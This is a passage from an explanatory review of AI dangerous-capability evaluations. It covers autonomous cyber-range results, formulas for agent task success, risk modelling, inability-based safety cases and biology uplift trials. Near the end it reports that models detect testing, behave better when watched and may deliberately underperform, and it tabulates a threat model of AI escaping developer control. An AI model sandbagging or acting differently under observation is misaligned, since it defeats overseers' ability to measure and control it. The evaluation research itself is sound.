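AISI avoids much of this arithmetic by testing whole attacks. It builds cyber ranges, simulated computer networks that a model has to break into without human help. A range called The Last Ones has 32 steps, from reconnaissance to taking over a company's whole network, and AISI estimates a human expert would need about 20 hours to finish it. Each run can use up to 100 million tokens, the fragments of words that language models process.

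| Reported in 2026 | Model | Range | Completed runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Claude Opus 4.6 | The Last Ones | 0 of 10 |
| April | Claude Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| May | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| May | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |
| May | GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| December | GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None |
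| December | GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

In the April tests, Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 steps and Opus 4.6 an average of 16, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. The network had no active defenders or defensive tools, and the models were not penalized for actions that would normally trigger an alert. AISI therefore said it could not tell whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended system.

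Scores on isolated tasks were higher. Mythos Preview solved 73% of AISI's expert-level hacking exercises, which test one skill at a time. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that Mythos Preview solved the six longest exercises on every attempt. Each was estimated to take an expert at least eight hours. GPT-5.5 solved five of the six on every attempt, but it completed The Last Ones in only three of ten runs.

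Small weaknesses in the parts could account for much of this gap. If the 32 steps were independent and equally hard, a model would need to succeed at each one 96.3% of the time to complete three runs in ten, and 98.4% of the time to complete six in ten. A difference of two percentage points is hard to detect in a set of short exercises. However, with only ten runs per model, the difference between three and six completed runs could itself be luck.

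Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares two OpenAI models on both kinds of test:

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Isolated tasks: simulated network attacks | 94% | 100% |
| Isolated tasks: finding and exploiting flaws | 85% | 100% |
| Isolated tasks: evading detection | 51% | 52% |
| Multi-stage operations | 27% | 59% |

Multiplying the three isolated scores, as if each operation needed one task of each kind, gives predicted success rates of 41% for Sol and 52% for Astra. The prediction is too high for Sol and too low for Astra, so it misses that success at whole operations more than doubled from Sol to Astra.

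Models with similar scores on isolated tasks can also differ on whole attacks. In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reported that the open-weight model DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5 on isolated tasks but did worse on The Last Ones than Claude Sonnet 4.5, a weaker model. Another open-weight model, GLM-5.2, did as well as Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. When a model stalled like this, AISI could not tell whether it lacked the skill for that step or the ability to keep planning over a long attack.

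The number of steps is a poor guide to difficulty. Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on an industrial control system, has only seven steps, as Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* notes, but Mythos Preview completed it less often than the 32-step range.

### A network with no planted route

AISI planted weaknesses in the earlier ranges for models to find, but it planted no route into Zero Energy, which simulates the network of a company doing sensitive research. The security company SpecterOps helped build the range, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped review its design. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported on 1 December that both models succeeded in every completed run. One further run by GPT-6 Astra ended early because of an unrelated technical fault.

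GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours, used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168, according to *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026). The two models formed hypotheses about the network, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen models do in its earlier ranges. Nobody could have written a complete set of component tests for this attack, because nobody knew its steps in advance.

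GPT-5.6 Sol had nearly completed the whole attack in The Last Ones, according to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*, but it failed every attempt at a harder one. Even a good result on one whole attack may be weak evidence of how a model will do on a harder one.

Zero Energy had automated protection on its machines but no security team to investigate alerts, and its network had no cloud systems or real users. A configuration mistake gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI intended, as if an attacker already had a foothold. AISI had also switched off the models' own cyber safeguards. Twelve successes in twelve runs suggest a true success rate of at least 78% under these conditions, but the conditions resemble the table row where failures do no lasting damage. In a company with a security team, one failed step during those 15 hours might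 end the attack.

The lack of internet access may also have held the models back, and Zorz notes that better software around the model, a bigger budget or human guidance could all improve the results. AISI calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling", as quoted in Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

AISI also reports that, in a separate project outside its ranges, a model discovered an attack that chained five independent steps to reach other users' data, for less than £150. AISI's engineers could follow the attack once they saw it, but thought a routine review would probably have missed it.

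### A half-life for AI agents

AISI took five months to design, build and secure Zero Energy, so testers would benefit from a formula that predicted success on long tasks from success on short ones. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple one. Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford University, used METR's data on how often models complete tasks of different lengths, measured by the time a skilled human would take. He suggested that an agent has a constant chance of failing during each minute of human work:

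chance of success = 0.5^(t/h)

Here t is the length of the task and h is the agent's half-life, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Doubling the length squares the success rate, so an agent with a half-life of one hour would complete a quarter of two-hour tasks and 0.4% of eight-hour tasks. It would succeed 99% of the time only on tasks less than a minute long, about 1/70 of its half-life.

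This is the same calculation as for ten steps without retries, with minutes in place of steps. Ord took the formula's fit to the data as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many subtasks that all have to succeed, and that agents were not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes. Humans seemed to do better. They completed about half of the tasks that took an hour and a half. At a constant failure rate, they would have completed about 6% of 12-hour tasks, but they completed more than 20%. Ord warned that this might be an illusion caused by averaging the results of people with different abilities.

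The formula fits only roughly. It predicts that an agent succeeds 80% of the time on tasks about a third as long as its half-life. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) reports that the tasks have to be shorter, between a sixth and a quarter of the half-life.

By February 2026, Ord had changed his mind. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, cites a new analysis in which the failure rate could rise or fall during a task. It added an exponent k to the formula:

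chance of success = 0.5^((t/h)ᵏ)

The failure rate is constant if k is 1 and falls as the task goes on if k is below 1. The estimates of k were about 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for humans. For the agent with a one-hour half-life, lowering k from 1 to 0.6 raises the predicted success rate on eight-hour tasks from 0.4% to 9% and reduces it on six-minute tasks from 93% to 84%. A tester who assumed a constant failure rate would therefore underestimate the agent's chance of completing a long attack.

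Zhao has since shown that these data cannot establish a falling failure rate. Suppose an agent has a 90% chance of completing one hour of an easy task and a 10% chance of completing one hour of a hard task, with a constant failure rate on each. If half the tasks are easy, it completes 50% of one-hour tasks. For two-hour tasks, it completes 81% of the easy ones and 1% of the hard ones, an average of 41%, whereas a single constant rate would predict 25%. The agent seems to become more reliable in the second hour only because most attempts that get past the first hour are on easy tasks. Ord had mentioned this possibility in a 2025 footnote.

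Running each task more than once helps to separate the two explanations. If every one-hour task were equally hard, the agent would succeed in both of two runs 25% of the time. With the mixture of easy and hard tasks, it would do so 41% of the time. Zhao applied a more general version of this comparison to METR's data and found no evidence that failure rates fall over the course of a task. For five of the strongest models in METR's earlier data, the results suggested that the rate rises, but this finding depends on assumptions that can't be checked with the data, and the results from the later data were less consistent. Zhao suggests testing models on the same task at several lengths.

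AISI's results are another reason not to extrapolate from task length alone. Under a constant failure rate, a model that completed 95% of eight-hour tasks would complete 88% of 20-hour tasks. GPT-5.5 did at least that well on most of the long exercises but completed the 20-hour range only 30% of the time, despite a much larger token allowance. The range probably requires something the exercises don't, such as keeping track of about 20 machines.

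### From benchmark scores to expected losses

SaferAI, a non-profit that studies AI risk, uses expert judgement to connect test scores to whole attacks. Its first study, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), describes criminals who attack large corporations. The scenario has six components: the existence of the criminals, their attempts, the probability of success at each of three steps, and the economic damage. Each probability is conditional on success at the earlier steps.

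The study estimated only one of the six components, the probability that the criminals develop and deploy working malware. SaferAI chose it because malware is closely related to coding, for which benchmarks already existed. That was a sensible place to start, but it follows the pattern that Touzet and colleagues criticised, in which researchers choose what to measure based on the measurements available.

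SaferAI's later *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) links the steps in a Bayesian network, in which the probability of each event depends on specified earlier ones. Experts consider an AI model's benchmark score and estimate the attackers' chance of success at each tactic, assuming the previous one succeeded. Because the experts are uncertain, each estimate is a range of values with different probabilities. A computer can draw repeatedly from these ranges and combine the results to produce a spread of possible losses instead of a single figure.

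In an invented example, criminals make 1,000 attempts a year and each success costs the victim £100,000. Without AI, their chances at three successive tactics are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.2, so they succeed 4% of the time and cause expected losses of £4 million. After seeing a new model's benchmark scores, experts raise their estimates of these chances to 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4, which triples the expected losses to £12 million. If all three estimates are 0.1 too high, the true figure is £6 million, and if all three are 0.1 too low, it is £21 million. Errors in opposite directions would partly cancel out, but experts who read the same benchmarks may well err in the same direction.

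The method gives an answer in money per year, which a government can compare with other risks. It also makes every assumption visible, so critics can replace those they disagree with. SaferAI presents the network as a starting point and expects to relax some of the assumptions later.

The assumption that each tactic depends only on the previous one is worth relaxing. An administrator's password stolen early in an attack might make a much later tactic easy, and estimates that link only consecutive tactics could miss that.

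The benchmarks also limit what the method can detect. SaferAI calculates a "saturated" level of risk, which is the expected annual losses if attackers had an AI system that could complete two specific benchmark tasks, one from Cybench and one from BountyBench. All models that can do both get the same estimate, even if some are much better than others at whole attacks. Irregular's scores show how much this could matter, because its isolated tasks left the two OpenAI models little room to differ.

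The experts' translation of scores into probabilities is the hardest thing to check, because nobody has records of otherwise identical criminals using models with different scores. SaferAI could at least ask its experts to predict how a new model will do on a cyber range, given only its benchmark scores, and compare their predictions with the results. Good predictions would make the translation more credible, although they would not test the experts' estimates of how many criminals will attempt attacks or how defenders will respond.

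### When failing one step is enough

Failing a single necessary step proves that a model cannot complete a pathway, even though passing every component test would not prove that it can. In this respect, it is easier for a developer to show that a model is safe than to show that it is dangerous. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) calls this kind of reasoning an inability argument, meaning an argument that the system is not capable enough to cause serious harm, even if it tries.

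*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl et al., 2024) sets out such an argument for cyberattacks. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable. The template starts from the claim that a model's cyber abilities pose no unacceptable risk and divides it into increasingly specific claims, each with its own evidence. Risk models identify the ways a model could cause harm, and proxy tasks provide evidence that it lacks the abilities needed to do so. Goemans and colleagues intended the template as a proof of concept and left many details uncertain.

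For the invoice fraud, a developer might need to support the claim that a model is no use to fraudsters because it cannot win an employee's trust. Besides a low score on a test of that step, the developer must show that the model fails at the alternatives, such as taking over the supplier's email account, and that the fraudsters could not do the step themselves or get another person or AI system to do it. Even then, the model could increase the harm by speeding up the fraudsters' research.

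The failure must also be genuine and close to complete. Ten failures in ten attempts are consistent with a true success rate as high as 26%. An attacker who can make 50 independent attempts would have a 92% chance of at least one success at a rate of 5%. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%, a tester needs about 300 attempts without a success.

Some failures on AISI's ranges were poor evidence of inability. In April, Mythos Preview failed to complete Cooling Tower because it got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, so the test revealed little about its ability to attack industrial equipment. By May, a newer version of the same model had completed the range. Thesis9 reports AISI's view that GPT-5.6 Sol might also have solved Zero Energy with more time, more tokens or different prompts.

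A developer can argue that a model is safe because it lacks a dangerous capability only while the model lacks it. According to Thesis9, OpenAI's safety document for the GPT-6.2 models places them at the company's highest level of cyber capability. AISI says its results support this rating. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra with tighter safeguards on higher-risk cybersecurity help and extra vetting for people who want broader access. OpenAI's case for releasing the model therefore has to rest on those measures.

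## Do proxy tasks measure the real obstacles?

Developers rely on proxy tasks to argue either that a model can complete a harm pathway or that it cannot. Test designers judge such tasks by two kinds of validity. Construct validity is whether a test measures the ability its designers say it measures. Predictive validity is how well its scores predict the outcome people care about, such as the number of successful frauds.

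In the study with the accounts clerks, the test would lack construct validity if models often succeeded by claiming that the researchers wanted the record changed, because a high score would not show that a model can win trust. A sound test of trust could still lack predictive validity if banks froze nearly every stolen payment, since better persuasion would then hardly increase the number of successful frauds. Conversely, an algebra exam lacks construct validity as a test of trust, but it might predict quite well which models help fraudsters most, because models that are good at algebra tend to be good at many other things. But the prediction would fail for a model trained mainly on algebra.

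People who argue about dangerous capability tests often mix up three questions: which step stops attackers, whether a task measures a model's ability to help with that step, and what follows from a high or low score. For example, a biologist who thinks laboratory skill is the main obstacle can accept that a virology exam measures virology knowledge very well and still learn little from a model's high score.

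### How hard is laboratory skill to learn?

In biology, much of the argument concerns tacit knowledge, know-how that people gain through experience and find hard to write down. In *Barriers to Bioweapons*, the biodefence scholar Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argued from the history of weapons programmes that hands-on skill and good organisation matter more than access to information. Kathleen Vogel, another scholar of biological weapons, has made a similar case. If they are right, a model that answers questions does not remove the main obstacle.

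Brent and McKelvey (2025), by contrast, argue in *Contemporary AI foundation models increase biological weapons risk* that safety assessments underestimate the danger because they wrongly assume that making biological weapons takes skills that are hard to put into words. In the version that RAND published that December, they support this with the case of a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build an explosive, and with past efforts to document how to produce contagious viruses.

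The Norwegian case shows that one determined person managed difficult practical chemistry. It is weaker evidence about biology. Aum Shinrikyo, for example, succeeded with nerve gas but failed with biological weapons. A single success is also little evidence of how many people tried and failed.

Part of the disagreement comes from using "tacit knowledge" to mean several things. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, a paper for the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, Jia, Bostock and Mak distinguish expert judgement that someone could write down but usually hasn't, bodily skill such as muscle memory, and knowledge spread across a team. A model can most easily supply the first kind. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's point about organisation is mostly about team knowledge, which a person working alone with a chatbot would still lack.

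Jia and colleagues also rank skills by how long they take to learn. They estimate that basic manual techniques take days with a supervisor and weeks without one, while adapting a procedure to local conditions takes months to years, and diagnosing an undocumented failure takes years. They accept that expert judgement is a real barrier for novices, but say the simplest path to misuse needs only foundational skills.

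Their argument depends most on that claim, which outsiders will find hard to check because defending it fully would require describing the path. Their other evidence is easier to weigh. They note that American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences in 2022, so many people learn laboratory work. But most of them had teachers, which a lone attacker might lack.

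### What a virology test measures

The best-known attempt to test practical knowledge is SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, released in 2025. Its questions, many with images, are about troubleshooting virology laboratory procedures, and the designers tried to choose ones whose answers are not online. Expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities, according to *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025), a review for the research group Epoch AI. Claude Mythos 5.1 has since scored 58%.

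The experts answered only the questions that suited them best, so the comparison does not favor the model. But both figures measure only how well questions were answered. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes the test as a measure of risk-relevant virology knowledge, not of the ability to carry out a biological attack from start to finish. The report's results also leave out the 172 of 279 questions that need images, so readers cannot compare its score directly with one from the full test.

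Other tests are further from laboratory work. Ho and Berg found that many questions in WMDP, the multiple-choice set, resemble those in a science quiz. In ProtocolQA, another benchmark, the model must spot artificial errors inserted into published procedures, although an attacker could look up the correct version. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, from November 2026, introduces a benchmark of 100 routine tasks that use raw experimental data. OpenAI built it partly because tests based on images chosen for scientific papers may miss the ambiguity of everyday results.

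Ho and Berg examined the biological risk tests of eight AI companies. They found no published tests from xAI, Mistral, Alibaba or DeepSeek. Automatically graded questions made up about 40% of Anthropic's tests, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. Ho and Berg had trouble interpreting many of the remaining tests. In one Anthropic trial, people with only the internet scored 25%, and Anthropic set its threshold for significant additional risk at five times that baseline, or 125%. Anthropic had not said whether scores could exceed 100%.

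### What follows from a high score?

Ho and Berg argue that a low score on these benchmarks is a good sign that a model adds little biological risk, while a high score is ambiguous. In a hypothetical example, an assessor thinks there is a 30% chance that a new model could substantially help a novice. A model that could help would pass the test 95% of the time, but one that could not would still pass 60% of the time, because the test leaves out laboratory work. A pass would raise the assessor's estimate only to about 40%, while a failure would lower it to about 5%.

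This asymmetry depends on good elicitation. It also means the test loses most of its value once every new model passes. According to Ho and Berg, most public multiple-choice biology tests had reached that point by mid-2025.

Even a realistic test can leave open how to respond to the risk. *Dangerous capability tests should be harder* considers a trial in which people do well both with and without AI. That result would be alarming, but safeguards on the model would do little to reduce the risk, because attackers wouldn't need the model.

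People also draw different conclusions from the same ambiguous evidence. In *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2024) concluded that the studies and models of the time did not support the popular concerns about AI and biological risk. Ho and Berg agreed that the companies' tests did not provide strong evidence that models could enable amateurs to build weapons, but thought Anthropic was largely justified in adding safeguards to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 because the company could not rule the danger out. The two readings of the evidence are compatible, but the positions differ over who should bear the burden of proof, which another benchmark would not resolve.

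### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

Putting people in a laboratory tests more directly whether models help with laboratory work. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, with very little laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 76 to use the internet with AI tools blocked, and 77 to use the internet and leading AI models. Everyone first had four hours of training in using language models. Vogel sat on the trial's advisory board.

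The participants then had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, from June to August 2025. They worked alone, without instruction, and had to choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. Their five harmless tasks together resembled the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

| Task | Success with internet only | Success with AI as well | Ratio (95% confidence interval) |
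|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks (main result) | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |
| Pipetting | 77.6% | 81.8% | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) |
| Cell culture (core) | 55.3% | 68.8% | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) |
| Molecular cloning (core) | 18.4% | 15.6% | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) |
| Virus production (core) | 11.8% | 18.2% | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) |
| RNA quantification | 6.6% | 10.4% | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) |

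Only nine people completed all three core tasks, five without AI and four with it. The confidence interval is therefore very wide, ranging from AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters to AI more than doubling it.

Hong and colleagues planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. A separate panel of experts and experienced forecasters predicted 12% and 27%. Because the actual rates were so low, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. If an assessor initially thought a doubling and no effect were equally likely, then learned only that the difference was not significant, they should still give the doubling about a 40% chance.

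The team also pooled all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI makes success at a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62 and an 86% probability that the effect is positive. The team chose this analysis after seeing that few people had succeeded, so it deserves less weight than the planned one. Active Site, which ran the trial, writes in *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* that the main result gives "some confidence there was not a large effect".

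Participants with AI had a more consistent advantage in partial progress. They did better at 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked, and they succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner on average. Among people who attended nearly every session, 80% of those with AI succeeded at cell culture, compared with 63% of those without it. That difference was statistically significant, but excluding dropouts makes the two groups less comparable. Cell culture showed the clearest gain, but more than half of the comparison group could already do it without AI, so the gain did little to help participants complete the whole sequence.

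The trial is itself a proxy, and Ho and Berg had warned in 2025 that such trials could underestimate or overestimate the difficulty of an attack. This trial could underestimate it because the organisers supplied the laboratory and materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain, and participants never had to join the tasks into one project. It could also overestimate the difficulty, since an attacker might be more determined than a paid volunteer and could work for longer than eight weeks.

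The models tested are also now dated. Participants mainly used the Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5 models and OpenAI's o3, o4-mini and GPT-4 series, without the filters that block dangerous requests. GPT-5 became available only in the last weeks of the study. Hong and colleagues caution against using their results to estimate the worst that leading models could do.

### Wrong advice or unskilled hands?

Models from the same period did much better on computer-based tests. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices with AI outperformed both novices with only the internet and experts on tasks relevant to biosecurity. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), which compares trials of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear uplift, reports a 4.16-fold gain in accuracy for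 the novices. The pooled estimate in the laboratory was 1.42.

The contrast suggests that computer-based tests overstate what novices can do in practice, though the two figures measure different things. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, warns against directly comparing uplift estimates from written tests with those from laboratory trials. It recommends separately measuring information gathering, planning, troubleshooting, physical work and recovery from failure.

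One explanation for the gap is that novices lack hands-on skill. Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any AI model, perhaps because a video can show a technique that is hard to describe in text. Another is that novices did not get good advice, or did not recognise bad advice. Experts write the questions in most benchmarks, using technical terms that a beginner would not know to use.

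The cloning task can help compare these explanations because it began with choices that participants could make entirely at a computer. Hong and colleagues recorded 56 of the 77 people with AI as requesting the right materials. Only 12 of those 56 (21%) succeeded, which seemed to show that most failures happened in the laboratory.

*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, November 2026), an analysis by SecureBio and RAND, examined the participants' notebooks and AI conversations. Many of the 56 had requested wrong materials along with the right ones, and then used the wrong ones. In their last attempts, 27 people used a wrong combination of materials and four more used the wrong method. Of the 29 who could have succeeded at the bench, 12 (41%) did.

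Of the 60 people who requested any materials, 31 failed at a decision they could have made correctly on a computer, and 17 decided correctly but failed in the laboratory. Both the decision and the laboratory work were therefore real obstacles. The models had often given incorrect advice, but Rodriguez, Mak and Admans report that 2026 models no longer make several of those mistakes and handle badly written questions better.

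If better models had led all 60 to the right choices, and 41% had then succeeded, about 25 of the 77 (32%) would have completed the task, compared with 18% in the group without AI. This estimate is optimistic, because the people who chose correctly may also have been better at laboratory work. It still suggests that the trial's result for cloning could change considerably even if participants' manual skills did not improve.

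Machines may also take over some of the manual work. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on three computer-based biology tasks, including writing code for laboratory robots. Every agent tested beat the median expert on all three. In three laboratory experiments, a robot running one model's code assembled DNA correctly. These experiments are better evidence of predictive validity than a high score alone, because the researchers checked that the code worked.

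*Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) discusses AutoDNA, a Chinese laboratory where AI agents turn ordinary requests into experiments. It reduces the skill its users need, but it is not evidence that a novice could do the same work, because people built and configured the laboratory, prepared its chemicals and dealt with some equipment failures. In Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's terms, the organisation supplies the skill when the user does not.

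### Hacking tests and real attackers

Hacking tests take place on a computer, as do most real cyberattacks, so they avoid the problem of hands-on skill. But Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025) argue in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* that a model's ability does not by itself show how often attackers would use it or how much damage they would do. Whether attackers adopt a model depends on whether it cuts their costs, lets them attack more targets, requires little expertise and helps them evade defences. The damage depends on who adopts it, whether it makes new kinds of attack possible, and how many new people can take part.

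Lukošiūtė and Swanda use phishing as an example. Researchers had shown that language models could write effective phishing emails, but the FBI recorded no notable increase in reported phishing in 2023, the first full year after ChatGPT's release. An industry group recorded a rise in phishing until March 2023 and then a sudden fall, which it attributed to the closure of a service that gave away domain names. They infer that writing the email was probably not the bottleneck, though they accept that attackers may have been slow to adopt AI.

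Phishing tests may not measure the right skill. Cormac Herley argued in 2012 that some scammers make their emails implausible on purpose, so that only the most gullible people reply. A test that rewards convincing emails would measure the wrong thing for those scammers, even if it measured writing ability well.

Lukošiūtė and Swanda then built a test around a use that AI companies had observed, in which attackers ask a chatbot for help with small technical problems. Their 100 questions revealed no malicious purpose. GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro answered at least 90% of the questions, and answered 33% to 55% of the questions correctly. The same models complied with only 8% to 34% of the openly criminal requests in an older benchmark. A developer who relied on the older benchmark would have greatly overestimated how much protection refusals provide.

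Despite these results, they rated the risk from this use as moderate, because AI sped up people who already had technical knowledge but did not let beginners carry out whole attacks. They thought it would be more worrying if AI automated what ransomware criminals do after breaking in, since that would save a lot of labour and allow many more attacks. Six months later, Anthropic reported the Claude Code extortion campaign. By asking what would save attackers labour, they had identified a use that soon appeared, though one case does not validate their framework.

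Defenders of contest-style exercises, such as Google DeepMind's searches for hidden flags, can reply that rising scores were also a warning of real operations. Scores on such exercises rose steeply between early 2025 and 2026, while attackers were beginning to hand much of their work to AI agents.

This is reasonable evidence that the exercises tracked the general direction of progress. It is weaker evidence that they measured what attackers need, because almost every ability of these models improved over the same period, and scores on an algebra exam would have risen too. The exercises do less well on the harder test of comparing models from the same period. For example, DeepSeek V4-Pro's scores on isolated tasks did not predict its weaker results on AISI's simulated company network.

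Events in 2025 and 2026 also weaken part of the case against the exercises. Lukošiūtė and Swanda could point to low adoption in early 2025, but attackers have since adopted AI widely. Assessors who had waited for evidence of adoption would have learned of the danger late. Lukošiūtė and Swanda acknowledge a similar objection: broad testing is useful as an early warning because nobody can reliably predict which abilities will become threats. They answer that researchers cannot study everything and need a way to set priorities.

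### Results that would change minds

For biology, repeating the laboratory trial with current models would be most informative. If novices with AI completed the whole sequence far more often than those without it, that would be strong evidence against the view that hands-on skill is the main obstacle. The view that the models' mistakes are to blame would be undermined if the advice was correct and novices still failed at the lab work as often as before. To tell these cases apart, researchers would need to record at each step whether the model's advice was right and whether the participant followed it, as the SecureBio and RAND analysis did afterwards.

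The trial would also need to be larger or last longer. With a success rate of 6.6% in the comparison group, researchers would need roughly 350 people in each group for a 90% chance of detecting a doubling of that rate. Fewer people would be enough if a longer trial let more of them succeed. Neither change would address Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's point about organisation unless some participants worked in teams and had to set up the laboratory themselves.

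Even a large effect in the laboratory would not translate directly into attacks. In Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters associated a hypothetical fivefold uplift in a repeat of the trial with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. Their estimates of biological risk moved much closer together after they saw the 2025 results and one another's forecasts, which suggests that such evidence can reduce the disagreement.

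In cybersecurity, Lukošiūtė and Swanda said they would worry if an open-weight model without safety training scored much higher on their questions, because beginners might then get more help than expected. They would also worry if free software automated the later stages of a ransomware attack. Supporters of contest-style exercises should lose confidence in them if scores repeatedly fail to predict which current model will do best against a whole network. AISI already has the results to check this for some models.

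SecureBio's *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy* calls uplift studies the strongest evidence of biological risk from AI, but says benchmarks still have a place below them. Laboratory trials are harder to repeat than benchmarks, mainly because they take so long. The 153-person trial occupied four people for more than a year, and in that time companies release several generations of models. Cost is a smaller obstacle. According to METR (2026), the trial cost $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench, another biology benchmark.

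## Which capabilities can give early warning?

A laboratory trial can take longer than the gap between two generations of models, so assessors also want quicker tests that give early warning before a model becomes dangerous. They can measure enabling capabilities, general abilities that many threat models require, such as working for long periods without help. They can also use precursor tasks, which they expect a model to manage before it acquires the dangerous capability.

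### Abilities that many threat models need

The table shows how much six enabling capabilities matter in each of four threat models. In the last one, AI systems speed up AI research beyond the pace at which people can supervise it.

| Enabling capability | Novice copying a known biological weapon | Cyberattack run by AI agents | AI system escaping its developer's control | Runaway AI research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
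| Long autonomous work | Not needed | Needed | Needed | Needed |
| Tool use | Not needed | Needed | Needed | Needed |
| Planning | Needed | Needed | Needed | Needed |
| Deception | Not needed | Useful | Needed | Not needed |
| Awareness of being tested | Not needed | Not needed | Useful | Not needed |
| AI research | Not needed | Not needed | Useful | Needed |

An assessor with ten threat models of five steps each would need 50 tests to cover every step, but only six to cover the abilities in the table. These six tests also stay relevant when attackers change their methods.

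General capability scores are much less specific, though. A company can't determine from a high planning score whether to prepare filters for biology questions or monitoring for fraud. General scores can also mislead. If a developer leaves virology papers out of the training data, the model's general scores may barely change while the danger falls. A model trained almost entirely on genetic sequences might fail an ordinary planning test and still help an expert design something harmful.

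Awareness of being tested affects the results for all the other abilities. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), AI systems can typically tell when they are being tested, and they behave better when they do. Capable models might also hold back on tests of ability, which would make a low score less reassuring. METR has improved the automated monitors it uses to catch cheating and deliberate underperformance. It is also considering highly realistic simulations, but is unsure whether they are feasible.

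### How closely hazard scores follow general ability

If dangerous knowledge rises in step with general ability, a general score can give warning with little extra testing. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) measured how closely the two are related. It combined the scores of 26 chat models on 12 general benchmarks into one number, weighted to capture as much of the variation between models as possible. This number accounted for about 71% of the variation. The paper then compared the models' ranking on it with their ranking on WMDP, the multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge.

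Models ranked in a very similar order on general ability and on the biology, chemistry and cybersecurity questions. The correlation with general ability was 0.88 for biology, 0.81 for chemistry and 0.86 for cybersecurity, where 1 means an identical order. It was 0.78 for GPQA, a graduate-level science exam that is not about weapons. The amount of computing used to train a model correlated even more strongly with its rank on the biology questions, at 0.91.

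General ability was a weaker guide to behaviour. More capable models were somewhat worse at resisting attempts to bypass their safeguards (correlations of −0.28 to −0.43) and more inclined to repeat a user's opinions back (a correlation of −0.67 with a score where higher means safer). An assessor could therefore use a general score to guess what a model knows, but would need separate tests of how it tends to behave.

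"Safetywashing" means presenting a gain in general ability as progress on safety. Ren and colleagues wanted safety benchmarks that measure something other than general ability. For early warning, a close correlation between a hazard test and a general ability score is convenient, but it also means the hazard test adds little information to the general score.

The models behind these correlations range from one with half a billion parameters to some of the largest open-weight models of early 2024. Almost any two tests of knowledge will rank such different models in the same order. But assessors usually need to compare a new model with its closest rivals, and the DeepSeek V4-Pro results show that models with similar scores on short tasks can still differ on whole attacks.

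Researchers have also tried to forecast hazard-related scores from general ability. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) tested six forecasting methods against past results. Some predicted a benchmark score directly from a model's release date or training compute, while others first predicted a general measure and then used it to predict the score. The forecasts described in Apollo Research's summary use a model's release date to predict its rating in head-to-head comparisons by users, then use that rating to predict its score on tests of hacking, programming and AI research. The team made separate forecasts for basic agents and for agents with optimised tools and prompts, so the date of a warning would depend on elicitation even if the general trend were reliable.

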